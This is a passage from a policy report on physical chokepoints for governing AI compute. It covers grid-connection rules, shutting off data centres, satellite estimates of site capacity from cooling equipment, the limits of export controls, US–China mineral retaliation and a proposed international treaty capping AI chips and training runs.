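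Politics also works against this kind of control, at least in the United States. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees interstate electricity, has moved to speed up data-centre connections. A new safety condition would slow them, and some operators would respond by generating their own power.

### What Ireland, Singapore and Québec have done

Several governments already attach special conditions to computing sites, though all of them did so for reasons of energy supply, cost or planning.

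Ireland's energy regulator has a connection policy specifically for data centres, which requires new ones to provide both new renewable generation and dispatchable generation, meaning plant that can run on demand. The policy shows that a regulator can treat data centres as a separate class and make them meet an expensive condition. It does not cover who uses the computers or for what. It could even weaken emergency control, because a data centre with a gas plant next door can more easily keep running when the grid cuts it off.

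Singapore limits the total amount of new data-centre capacity and invites operators to compete for it. The current round offers at least 200 megawatts, with more available for projects that use new forms of green energy. Two hundred megawatts would run about 51,000 Rubin GPUs at 3.9 kW each. Singapore's approach shows that a government can ration computing sites and choose among applicants on public policy grounds.

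Singapore's experience also shows the limits of this kind of control. When Singapore paused new data centres from 2019 to 2022, operators built many across the strait in Johor, Malaysia. Its rationing of data-centre capacity has not kept out Chinese companies either. The winners of a pilot round in 2023 included GDS, a Chinese data-centre operator, and a consortium with ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Singapore was choosing efficient projects, and the scheme did not commit it to American aims.

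Québec has the closest precedent, because its rules depend on what the computers do. The public utility, Hydro-Québec, charges a separate rate to customers that use at least 50 kW for cryptocurrency mining. A customer that requests a connection for another purpose but is found to be mining within five years faces different charges. For AI, 50 kW would be a very low threshold, about what 13 Rubin GPUs use.

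Hydro-Québec can also order cryptocurrency miners, with two hours' notice, to cut their demand to 5 per cent of its recent peak for up to 300 hours a year. An AI developer under the same contract would lose at most about 285 hours of full operation, or 3 per cent of the year. Such cuts help the grid on cold winter evenings but would barely slow a training run. To stop a run, a government would need the legal power to restrict electricity without the 300-hour limit.

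The rule on use would also be harder to apply to AI. Bitcoin mining machines do practically nothing else, so an inspector who sees them knows what the customer is doing. But the same GPU can train a language model, forecast the weather or serve a shopping website. Power readings may give some clues, but the customer's own records would matter more.

The European Union has a broader but less demanding rule. Owners of data centres with at least 500 kW of computing equipment must report their energy and water use every year to a common database. Two Rubin racks would exceed this threshold, and the rule applies in all 27 member states. It is the best evidence that several countries can collect the same facts about data centres, although each enforces the rule only at home and none requires owners to report what their computers are running.

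### Cutting off a running site

Utilities have cut very large loads at short notice. During the Texas winter emergency of February 2021, the grid operator ordered cuts that reached about 10.5 gigawatts, roughly the demand of ten one-gigawatt AI sites. Kazakhstan's state electricity company cut off cryptocurrency miners during a power shortage, which shows that a government can single out one kind of computing. Google has agreed with American utilities to reduce its data centres' demand by up to 1 gigawatt at critical times. The cuts in Texas and Kazakhstan were temporary measures to protect the grid, and Google's contract is voluntary.

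A hostile or unwilling operator would be harder to shut down. Most large data centres have batteries and diesel generators, often with fuel for a day or more, and a site with its own gas plant could run for as long as it received gas. An order to disconnect would have to cover the generators and the fuel, and someone would have to enforce it on site.

A power cut can also shut down services unrelated to AI. One building may run an AI developer's models alongside hospital records or payment systems, and unless the operator has separated the circuits in advance, they all lose power together. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so an interruption delays them but does not erase the model. If they have stored a copy elsewhere, they can carry on at another site.

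Within those limits, being able to disconnect a site is useful because doing so can stop existing chips within hours. Testing the procedure in advance would matter as much as the legal power to disconnect a site, because operators and officials need to know which circuits feed which customers.

Only the government that controls a territory can use its grid connections as a lever. The United States cannot attach conditions to a connection in Inner Mongolia, and a Chinese utility would not disconnect a Chinese laboratory at Washington's request. Grid rules can therefore work across borders in two ways. Governments could promise one another to apply similar rules at home, or a country could apply its rules to the foreign companies it hosts.

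Host countries matter most for rented computing, where their help could make the American rule on remote access easier to enforce. If Malaysia required large data centres to list their main customers before connecting to the grid, officials could check the list against the site's owner, contracts and equipment. No host country has adopted such a condition for AI safety, and Malaysia has a commercial reason not to be the first because Johor is growing as a data-centre hub.

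## Cooling equipment as a lever and as evidence

Almost all the electricity a data centre uses becomes heat because of the resistance in its circuits. Without cooling, the chips would slow down within seconds and then shut off. A site therefore cannot use more power for long than its cooling equipment can remove as heat, so governments could try to withhold that equipment, or count it to find out how big a site is.

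### From the chip to the outdoor air

Fans alone used to cool most servers, but they cannot cool the newest racks. The 72 GPUs in a Rubin rack are rated at about 166 kW combined. Fans would have to push about nine cubic metres of air through the cabinet every second to remove that heat, if the air warmed by 15°C. Four litres of water a second, warming by 10°C, would remove the same amount.

Ostrovsky's *What you need to know about AI energy use* explains how liquid cooling works. Coolant flows through fine channels in a cold plate, a metal block that sits against each processor, and picks up heat. Hoses carry the warm coolant to a coolant distribution unit, a cabinet with pumps, filters and a heat exchanger. Thin metal walls in the heat exchanger let heat pass to the building's water without mixing the two liquids, which keeps dirt from the building's pipes out of the cold plates' narrow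 channels.

The building's water then carries the heat outdoors, where operators use one or more of these:

- **Dry coolers** are large radiators with fans. They work only while the outdoor air is cooler than the water.
- **Chillers** have a compressor and a refrigerant, like a domestic fridge. They can make water colder than the outdoor air, but the compressor uses a lot of electricity.
- **Evaporative cooling towers** spread warm water through moving air, and the water that evaporates takes heat with it. They use little electricity, but a one-gigawatt site that lost all its heat this way would evaporate about 35,000 tonnes of water a day.

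### Why cooling is a weak lever

The supply of cooling equipment is spread across several countries, including China. Carrier and Trane in the United States, Daikin in Japan, and Midea and Gree in China all make large chillers. Suppliers of coolant distribution units include Vertiv in the United States, Schneider Electric in France and Delta in Taiwan. Dozens of Chinese companies, including Envicool, are investing in liquid cooling, according to a South China Morning Post report cited by Tom's Hardware. If the United States and its allies refused to sell cooling equipment, buyers could get it from China, as they could with transformers.

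Buyers also wait less time for cooling equipment than for power equipment. *Supply chain* (2026), by the construction consultancy Linesight, puts the wait for chillers, air handlers and cooling towers at about 20 to 43 weeks worldwide. Large generators take 100 weeks or more in the Americas and Europe. In Europe, the wait for air-cooled chillers was about 42 weeks in 2025, and Linesight expected it to fall to 36 to 40 weeks in 2026.

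A July article on Asia by Linesight (2026) reports longer waits, often more than a year, for chillers, transformers and backup power systems. That figure covers all three kinds of equipment, while the longer study breaks waits down by type and region, so the study's shorter figures are probably the better guide for chillers.

Uptime Institute (2026), which researches and certifies data centres, surveyed 445 owners and operators in autumn 2025. Thirty per cent expected supply disruption to affect cooling equipment most over the next two to three years, a larger share than named servers or switchgear. However, *Supply chains show signs of stability, but delays persist* (Uptime Institute, 2025) reports that the same survey found fewer disruptions in 2025 than at any point in the past five years. Linesight found that more than 80 per cent of the suppliers of slow-to-deliver equipment are investing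 in new or larger factories, and *Manufacturers Can Barely Keep Up With the Data Center Gold Rush* (De Lombaerde, 2026) lists Carrier among the companies adding capacity.

Chillers also cool hospitals, offices, shopping centres, drug factories and chip fabs. A ban on selling chillers to a country would hurt all these users, and AI companies could outbid most of them, as they can for transformers.

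The outdoor equipment is easy to substitute. Rubin racks accept coolant warm enough that an operator who could not buy chillers could use dry coolers for most or all of the year. The operator could also rent chillers. Trane (2026) rents air-cooled chillers of up to 2 MW to data centres, and about 500 of the largest would cool a one-gigawatt site.

The cooling parts inside the building are harder to do without, because a rack designed for liquid cooling cannot run on air. But they are ordinary hardware, since a cold plate is machined metal and a coolant distribution unit is mainly pumps, pipes and a heat exchanger. These systems are hard to build cleanly and without leaks at very large scale, and suppliers in Stevens (2026), *Liquid cooling supply chain demands mean building past forecasts*, discuss hose assembly and coolant cleanliness. A country with a normal engineering industry could probably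 learn to do this in months, whereas China has spent years learning to make high-bandwidth memory.

The main advocates of hardware controls do not propose cooling as the primary chokepoint. CNAS argues for controlling chips, FDD Action for lithography tools, and Patel and colleagues for memory. A host government could stop a site by cutting off the water to its evaporative cooling towers, but it could usually cut off the electricity too.

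### How to estimate a site's capacity from its cooling

Cooling is much more useful as evidence than as a lever. A data center's heat has to reach the outdoor air, so most large AI sites keep rows of cooling machines on the roof or beside the building, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) points out that machines of that size are hard to hide. Finding an undeclared site is a separate problem. Epoch AI estimates a site's capacity once its location is known.

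1. Buy a satellite image in which each pixel covers 30 cm or less, and identify the type of cooling. Air-cooled chillers are boxes with many small fans, 24 on each unit at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas. Cooling towers have fewer and much larger fans.
2. Count the units and fans, and measure the fans' diameter and the floor area of each unit.
3. Convert those measurements into the heat that one unit can remove. Epoch AI worked out the relationship from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products.
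4. Calculate the power of the computing equipment (IT power), then the power of the whole site:

IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

site power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment must also remove. Peak power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the site's maximum power divided by its maximum IT power. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better information.

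### Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia

Huawei's data centre at Horinger shows how much an outsider can learn about a Chinese site from its cooling equipment. The campus has three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings, and Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, compared their roofs. One building in the north zone had three cooling towers and a few small chillers, and its neighbour had no visible cooling equipment. Neither could cool many AI chips. Four finished buildings in the other two zones had dense rows of towers and chillers, and their combined IT power was estimated at 286 MW using the cooling model.

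The cooling equipment also showed which buildings were running. One image had what looked like water vapour above a tower, and in another the fans had coloured "ghosts". A satellite records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade appears in a different place in each colour. Cottier and Bye concluded that three of the four buildings were operating and that the fourth would start operating by December 2026.

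Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page then multiplies the buildings' capacity by about 76 per cent, the reported share of racks in use across the wider Horinger development area. This gives an estimate of 170 MW for the three running buildings, or 216 MW with the fourth.

To estimate computing capacity from power, Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it was selling four months before the building opened. That gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 older 910Bs, equivalent to 81,000 H100s (90 per cent interval: 36,000 to 141,000).

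An interval this wide is good enough for some questions. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times Horinger's estimated computing power, and would still have about eight times as much if Horinger were at the top of the interval. But if a treaty limited each site to the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, the estimate could not show whether Huawei was complying.

### How far the estimates are off

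How much heat a cooling unit removes depends on how its owner runs it, and fan speed is one factor, according to TechSpot. Based on product specifications alone, a site's real cooling capacity could therefore be half or twice what Epoch AI's model predicts.

In practice the errors have been smaller. Where Epoch AI could compare the model's results with another estimate, such as one based on the number of chips, they were between 77 and 118 per cent of that estimate. This range understates the model's error, because Epoch AI had adjusted the model using the same reference data after larger initial errors. More cautiously, Epoch AI expects 80 per cent of IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For Horinger's 286 MW, that means roughly 200 to 400 MW.

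| Site | Estimate | Figure for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Google, Omaha, one building | 210.5 MW of cooling | About 212 MW, from the water flow in a permit |
| OpenAI, Abilene, one building | 139–190 MW of site power, from six sources including the cooling model | About 144 MW, from the 103 MW of IT power that the developer reported and a PUE of 1.4 |
| xAI, Colossus, Memphis | About 200–500 MW of site power | 300 MW in published plans |
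| Microsoft, Fairwater, Wisconsin | 1.5 GW | Unrealistic for a building of that size |

Abilene has the firmest reference figure. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* page, Oracle told investors in September 2026 that six buildings there had 618 MW, exactly six times the 103 MW the developer had reported for each. The comparison for Colossus comes from the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, and the estimate's range is so wide that a match proves little.

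The Omaha result looks like the best of the four, but it tests only part of the method. Epoch AI counted seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and the permit gave a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute. At the industry's standard conversion, the cooling capacities implied by the fans and by the water flow agree to within 1 per cent. But Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* page lists each building at 79 MW of IT power, while putting the towers' full 210.5 MW into the formula, with a PUE of 1.2, would give at least 175 MW. Google probably installed spare towers, or sized them for the hottest and most humid days. The permit therefore confirms that Epoch AI can estimate a cooling tower's capacity from above, but that capacity can be more than twice what the computers need.

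The Fairwater mistake came from the first step. Epoch AI identified the equipment as evaporative towers and later learned that it was air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. Analysts can make a similar mistake by adding up the capacities of machines that work in series. A water-cooled chiller passes its heat to a cooling tower, so counting both would count the same heat twice.

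According to the Federation of American Scientists, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or the power they use. Epoch AI's later results weaken their argument about power, but their argument about chips still holds because chips can't be seen from above. Cottier and Bye had to use Huawei's sales to make inferences about Horinger's chips.

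### Sites with little cooling to count

Some data centres have no obvious cooling equipment outside. Amazon's standard design has no visible fans but can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover this design, which Epoch AI expects to become less practical as chips draw more power.

River and sea cooling could cause larger errors. Google cools its data centre in Hamina, Finland, with seawater instead of chillers and towers. A site that sheds 100 MW into water warming by 10°C needs about 2.4 tonnes of water a second, which a single underground pipe 1.3 metres wide can carry. Counting only fans at such a site would give a minimum that is far too low, or zero, so the analyst has to use the substation, the backup generators or the permit for taking and returning the water. Thermal images might also show warm water at the outlet.

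Shared heat networks, which pipe a data centre's waste heat to nearby homes, usually distort the estimate less. Homes need little heat in summer, so the operator normally keeps enough coolers for the full load, and an analyst can count those. If the heat went to a factory that needed it all year, the operator might install fewer coolers, and the estimate would be too low. The network company also meters the heat it receives. If the network took all of the site's heat, an inspector with access to those readings could work out how much power the site had used hour by hour, which satellites cannot show.

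## The case against relying on any physical input

Three objections apply to all five inputs, even those with a single supplier. A country that cannot buy an input has more reason to make its own. Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute. And a government under pressure can retaliate by withholding goods that its opponents need.

### Whether controls speed up self-sufficiency

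Export controls send Chinese chip factories to local toolmakers, which need customers to learn what goes wrong in daily use. A factory that can buy ASML's machines has little reason to try an unproven local one. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, argues that the controls have held back Huawei and SMIC in the short term but sped up Chinese alternatives, which he puts one to two generations behind the best Western products.

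National figures show no clear acceleration. The equipment figures below come from SEMI, the industry's trade association, and the chip counts come from China's National Bureau of Statistics. The United States introduced its broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools in October 2022.

| Year | Chipmaking equipment sold in China | Chips made in China |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $13.1 billion | 174 billion |
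| 2019 | $13.5 billion | 202 billion |
| 2020 | $18.7 billion | 261 billion |
| 2021 | $29.6 billion | 359 billion |
| 2022 | $28.3 billion | 324 billion |
| 2023 | $36.6 billion | 351 billion |
| 2024 | $49.6 billion | 451 billion |

Sales of chipmaking equipment in China grew by about 31 per cent a year from 2018 to 2021 and by 19 per cent a year from 2021 to 2024. Growth in chip output slowed more, from 27 per cent a year to 8 per cent. But 2021 was a boom year for chips worldwide and 2022 was a slump. From 2022 to 2024, equipment sales grew by 32 per cent a year, about as fast as before the controls. Some of that growth came from stockpiling foreign machines, not from replacing them with domestic ones. Chip output is also a poor measure of AI capacity, because a chip for a kettle counts as much as a Huawei Ascend.

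China also began expanding its chip investment before the controls. Beijing set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, then added a second fund of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion in 2024.

The year 2022 is also not a clean dividing line between the periods before and after controls, because Washington blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and cut it off from TSMC in 2020. SMIC was selling 7 nm chips before October 2022, so that month's controls cannot explain them, though the earlier measures against Huawei might. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a Huawei programme to remove American components from its whole supply chain. Huawei replaced Android fairly easily because it could build on open-source software. Chip-design software is much harder to replace because a newcomer has to write most of it from scratch.

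Beijing also pushes domestic chips over foreign ones when both are available. After Washington allowed sales of the H200, Chinese companies still needed Beijing's approval to buy it, according to Graylin. Liu (2026) reports in *China chip substitution accelerates as chill effect looms* that Beijing is directly pressuring Chinese AI companies to use local chips. That weakens the argument that selling Nvidia's chips to China would keep it dependent on them.

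Progress since then has been uneven. The state-run Global Times reports that Huawei now expects its Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters early (Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*). CXMT's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was seven times that of a year earlier, but its chief executive credited new capacity and a worldwide memory shortage (Zhang (2026), *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). Hsiao (2026) finds that Chinese factories making older types of chip are full and profitable, but that gaps remain in lithography, high-end measuring equipment and the most advanced chips (*China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*).

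Controls have probably sped up China's replacement of restricted inputs, though nobody can measure well by how much. They can still be worth having. Suppose China would take 12 years to replace an input it could still buy, and eight years under a ban. The ban would reduce China's output for eight years, but China's opponents would lose their leverage four years earlier. Someone who expects the decisive period in AI to fall within those eight years should accept that trade, while someone who expects a longer contest has reason to refuse it.

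CSIS adds that a late start matters less than scale. It projected that China would have about 4.6 million AI chips at the end of 2025, including 2.7 million Nvidia models designed to comply with export limits, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. China could pool enough of its chips to match the largest American training clusters of the time, but it could not easily do so once a single model needs millions of chips, which CSIS expects by 2030.

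### The same result from less compute

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining, the first stage of training, halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, according to an estimate by researchers at Epoch AI and MIT cited by S&P Global (2026). The estimate is uncertain, with a range of about five to 14 months.

If the computing requirement halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of 2.8 in a year and 23 in three years. A training run that takes 100,000 GPUs today would then need about 4,400 of the same GPUs in three years, with an uncertainty range of 700 to 17,000. Running models is also becoming more efficient. Google says a Gemini text prompt used one thirty-third as much energy in May 2025 as a year earlier.

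Fixed limits therefore go out of date. The American rule on rented compute lets a Chinese company rent about 760 H200s in a foreign data centre without a licence. If the trend continues, in three years those chips could do training work that takes about 17,000 H200s today.

Developers with the most compute benefit from the same software improvements. Chris McGuire estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 4 per cent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power. A developer with that fraction of a leader's compute would need about 37 months of software progress to do what the leader can do now, and the leader would keep improving in the meantime. Some efficiency gains also require new hardware. Nvidia says Rubin can train one common type of model with a quarter of the GPUs that Blackwell needs, but a company that cannot buy Rubin would not get that gain.

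Greater efficiency has not reduced the demand for chips either. S&P Global finds that people use more AI as it gets cheaper, and sees no sign of compute use slowing. Even when two developers have equally good models, the one with more chips can serve more users and run more experiments.

### Distillation and the size of the gap

Chinese models trail American ones by much less than 37 months. Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may be part of the reason. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, collects the answers and any accompanying reasoning, and trains its own model to produce similar text. The developer thus benefits from trial and error that the stronger model's owner has already paid for.

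A small model can improve more by training on a larger model's answers than by trial and error. *DeepSeek-R1*, a 2025 paper from DeepSeek, compares two models with 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns). The one trained by trial and error on problems with checkable answers solved 47 per cent of a set of hard competition maths problems. The one trained on answers from DeepSeek's far larger R1 model solved about 73 per cent.

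On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of use forbid customers to build competing models through distillation, but the technique is not itself illegal.

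In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026), an American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap between American and Chinese AI, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Graylin says that practically all labs distil one another's models, and that researchers in China publish more than 40 per cent of the world's AI papers. That share shows that China has the talent to make progress of its own, but not how a particular company trained its model. Borrowing also goes the other way, as when the American company Cursor built its Composer 2 coding model by further training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download.

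The measured gap depends on the task. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. Graylin puts Chinese models in general two to three months behind, down from 12 to 14 months. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI put downloadable models six to seven months behind in October. All three estimates compare released models, so they leave out any that American labs have not yet released.

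A three-month gap is strong evidence that chip controls have not kept Chinese developers far behind, but weaker evidence that compute does not matter, because those developers were also renting and smuggling Nvidia chips. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to Nvidia chips abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) in The Business Times. Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, cites a CNBC report that tighter chip access and limits on distillation could together widen the gap through 2027. A company that relies on distillation also needs someone else to build a stronger model first.

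### China's minerals and the truce

China retaliates mainly by restricting minerals. It refines more than 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in strong magnets and heat-resistant coatings, and produces nearly all the world's raw gallium. Several of its restrictions came within days of a Western one.

| Western measure | Chinese measure |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2023: the Netherlands requires licences for advanced chipmaking equipment | 3 July 2023: China announces licences for gallium and germanium |
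| 2 December 2024: the United States restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools | 3 December 2024: China bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
| April 2025: the United States raises tariffs | April 2025: China requires licences for seven rare earths |
| 30 September 2025: the United States extends its blacklist to companies that listed firms own | 9 October 2025: China adds five rare earths and covers foreign products that contain Chinese ones |

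Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed a truce when they met in South Korea on 30 October 2025. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists each side's concessions. China suspended the October rules for a year and promised general licences for rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite. It also agreed to drop its retaliatory tariffs, end its investigations of American chip companies and buy soybeans. The United States cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by 10 percentage points and suspended port fees on Chinese ships and the blacklist extension, known as the Affiliates Rule, for a year.

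China's retaliation therefore won a pause in one American export control. The list contains no change to the limits on AI chips, HBM or lithography machines. Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, but nothing published shows that the truce was the reason.

Mineral supplies did not fully recover. In 2025 the White House described the general licences as the "de facto removal" of controls that China had imposed since 2023. Six months later, in *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), the White House said China had again promised to address shortages of yttrium, scandium, neodymium and indium. The April 2025 licensing of seven rare earths is still in force, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In the AI supply chain, yttrium compounds line the chambers of etching machines and protect the blades of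 gas turbines, and neodymium magnets move the wafer in lithography machines.

On 9 November 2026, China extended the pause on its October 2025 rules by two months, to 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). The US Bureau of Industry and Security extended its suspension of the Affiliates Rule to the same date that day. China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony until 27 January but still forbids sales to American military users, according to Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026).

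Retaliation is not automatic, however. Washington published its rule on rented compute on 16 November. Three days later, Trump and Xi had a friendly meeting in Shenzhen, although their disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). On 24 November, China announced the extension for gallium and germanium. Restricting mineral exports also gives other countries a reason to find substitutes, just as chip controls do for China. The United States signed minerals agreements with Japan, Malaysia and Thailand in 2025.

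China's draft controls on AI technology, published on 16 October 2026, are harder to call retaliation. They cover 23 technologies, including the design of some stacked AI chips. They would apply to any model that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's top ten (南风窗, *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, 2026). Companies could still sell access to such models over the internet, and models already released as open source would be exempt (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026).

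Officials call the revision routine and say it is not aimed at any country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs*. 南风窗 links it to Manus, a Chinese AI start-up that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta for $2–2.5 billion before Beijing blocked the deal in April 2026. The draft looks more like an attempt to keep technology at home than a response to American chip rules, but it would also add to what Beijing can withhold.

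Graylin also fears that disputes over chips crowd out talks on AI safety. So far the disputes and the talks have continued side by side. In September 2026, with the chip controls in place, Washington and Beijing set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI.

### Which inputs each objection damages most

Chinese substitutes most weaken the case for controlling immersion lithography, because they may be in regular use before a ban on new foreign machines reduces China's output of AI chips. EUV machines are much harder for China to replace. The HBM ban will become less effective as CXMT improves, but it was already limiting Huawei's best chips in 2026. Transformers and cooling equipment are hardly relevant, because China already makes its own.

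Falling compute requirements weaken any lever that acts slowly. If a ban takes three years to reduce a country's chip supply, its developers will by then need about one twenty-third of the compute to match today's results. Limits on finished chips act faster, but officials have to keep lowering them to block the same capability. Cutting off a site's electricity loses the least effectiveness, because efficient software still needs power. Distillation gets around controls on all five inputs because it needs only access to the stronger model. The companies that sell that access are better placed to stop it than customs officers.

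Retaliation is the biggest problem for power equipment. If Western countries refused to sell transformers, China, the largest manufacturer, could respond with an embargo that would hurt them more than theirs hurt China. Controls on lithography and HBM are also exposed to retaliation, because the Dutch, Japanese and South Korean governments would face China's anger over a policy that mainly Washington wants. Conditions that a government puts on its own grid connections give Beijing the least to retaliate against, unless they single out Chinese customers.

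## Whether the aim is to deny a rival or to limit everyone

If the aim is for China to have less AI than the United States, the lever must be an input that friendly countries make and China cannot. Every AI chip that Huawei produces therefore makes chips a weaker lever. Limiting AI in both countries instead requires an input that each can declare and let the other count, whoever made it. A Huawei chip in Inner Mongolia then matters as much as an Nvidia chip in Texas, provided that China declares it.

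In *The Compute Coalition*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) argue for something close to denying a rival. They want democracies to host most of the world's AI data centres. In 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the most advanced AI computing clusters and China had 14 per cent. They think a clear lead for democracies would make AI safer, because a close race pushes developers to cut corners and authoritarian governments tend to hide failures.

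Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue for limiting everyone in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every mental task. They think it could wipe out humanity whoever builds it, so it would not help for the United States to get there first. They estimate that if the United States paused, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months, though some measures now put the gap at about three. If China paused too, the next country might catch up in a couple of years, so they want the limit to cover everyone.

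The two groups therefore disagree about whether the main danger is the wrong government having powerful AI or anyone having it. Trying to deny a rival also makes it harder to limit everyone. Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to smuggle chips and hide their stocks, and those chips would be the hardest to find when compiling a register later. If the Chinese government declared its factories' output, it would also give Washington a list of targets for the next round of controls.

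### Who could withhold each input

| Input | Who could deny it to China | Whose consent matters most | What a limit on everyone would have to include |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | United States, with Taiwan | Washington's, since American companies design the chips | Huawei's chips as well as Nvidia's |
| Lithography tools | Netherlands for EUV; Netherlands and Japan for immersion | The Hague's and Tokyo's | Machines already in China and those it builds |
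| HBM | South Korea and the United States | Seoul's | Chinese output, mainly from CXMT |
| Power equipment | Nobody for transformers; the United States, Germany and Japan for the largest gas turbines | Beijing's, for a transformer embargo on any third country | Each government's rules for its own grid |
| Cooling equipment | Nobody | Beijing's, for an embargo on any third country | Little, except as evidence of a site's size |

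The United States can claim authority over foreign goods made with American technology, but CSIS finds that no ally has an equivalent power. Allied governments can require licences for particular goods but are less able to block particular buyers. Japan's blacklist covers only organisations linked to weapons of mass destruction or certain military uses, and EU countries have no such list, so they must use sanctions instead. The Wassenaar Arrangement also forbids measures aimed at a single country.

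Taiwan is a partial exception because some of its controls on advanced chips apply to China as a whole. China has broader legal powers than any of these allies. It has passed at least five economic-security laws since 2020, and its export rules can single out one country or apply to goods made abroad.

A limit on everyone would need the consent of governments that a policy of denial can bypass. The Netherlands could stop China buying EUV machines without Beijing's agreement, but nobody can count the chips in Chinese data centres unless Beijing cooperates. Chips made in China would weaken a limit less than they would weaken denial, because they would count towards the limit. New Chinese factories would still make counting harder, since inspectors would have more places to watch.

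### A treaty with the United States and China in charge

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published its proposal as a full draft treaty in November 2025. An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its first members, and both would have to agree to every decision. A technical body under the council would keep the registers and send inspectors.

The treaty would cover any group of AI chips with more total computing power or more memory than 16 H100s. Chips count as a group if they are in the same place, are linked by fast connections or work together over a network. The memory limit is 1,280 gigabytes. Five of Nvidia's B300s or 11 of Huawei's 910Cs would exceed it, so a single modern server with eight GPUs could too. The current American rule on rented compute starts at a total about 47 times as high. Few individuals would be affected by the treaty,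 since 16 H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025.

Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, each government would have to find every such group of chips on its territory, put it in a declared site and send the technical body a list of the chips' locations and serial numbers. The government would update the list at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would stay on the list until inspectors certified its destruction.

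Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Someone with a few dozen GPUs might have to move them to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The treaty also lets the technical body order a country to use fewer sites if there are too many to monitor.

A separate set of rules would limit training by the total number of calculations in a run.

| Training run | Rule |
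|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and developers may use only methods on an approved list |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| More than 10²³ of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The ban starts at less training compute than many existing models used. DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and 50 to 100 models had passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. China's draft export controls on AI models start at 10²⁶.

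The chip limit is low enough to support the training limit. Running at half their top speed for 8-bit calculations, 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. An owner of unmonitored chips could therefore do small experiments but could not finish a banned run in any practical time. At the same half speed, a one-gigawatt site with 570,000 H100s would reach 10²⁴ in half an hour.

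Better software would undo this arrangement. If the compute needed for a given result falls by two-thirds each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then after three years 16 unmonitored H100s could do in 27 days work that now takes them two years. The treaty would therefore restrict research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and into more efficient AI chips. These restrictions are the treaty's most intrusive part, but the chip limit would not last without them.

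The draft would let owners keep running existing models because, in August 2025, models did not seem able to speed up AI research much by themselves. AI now does a growing share of research at the leading companies, so a treaty signed today would probably also have to restrict what people use the models for.

### How the treaty would handle chip factories

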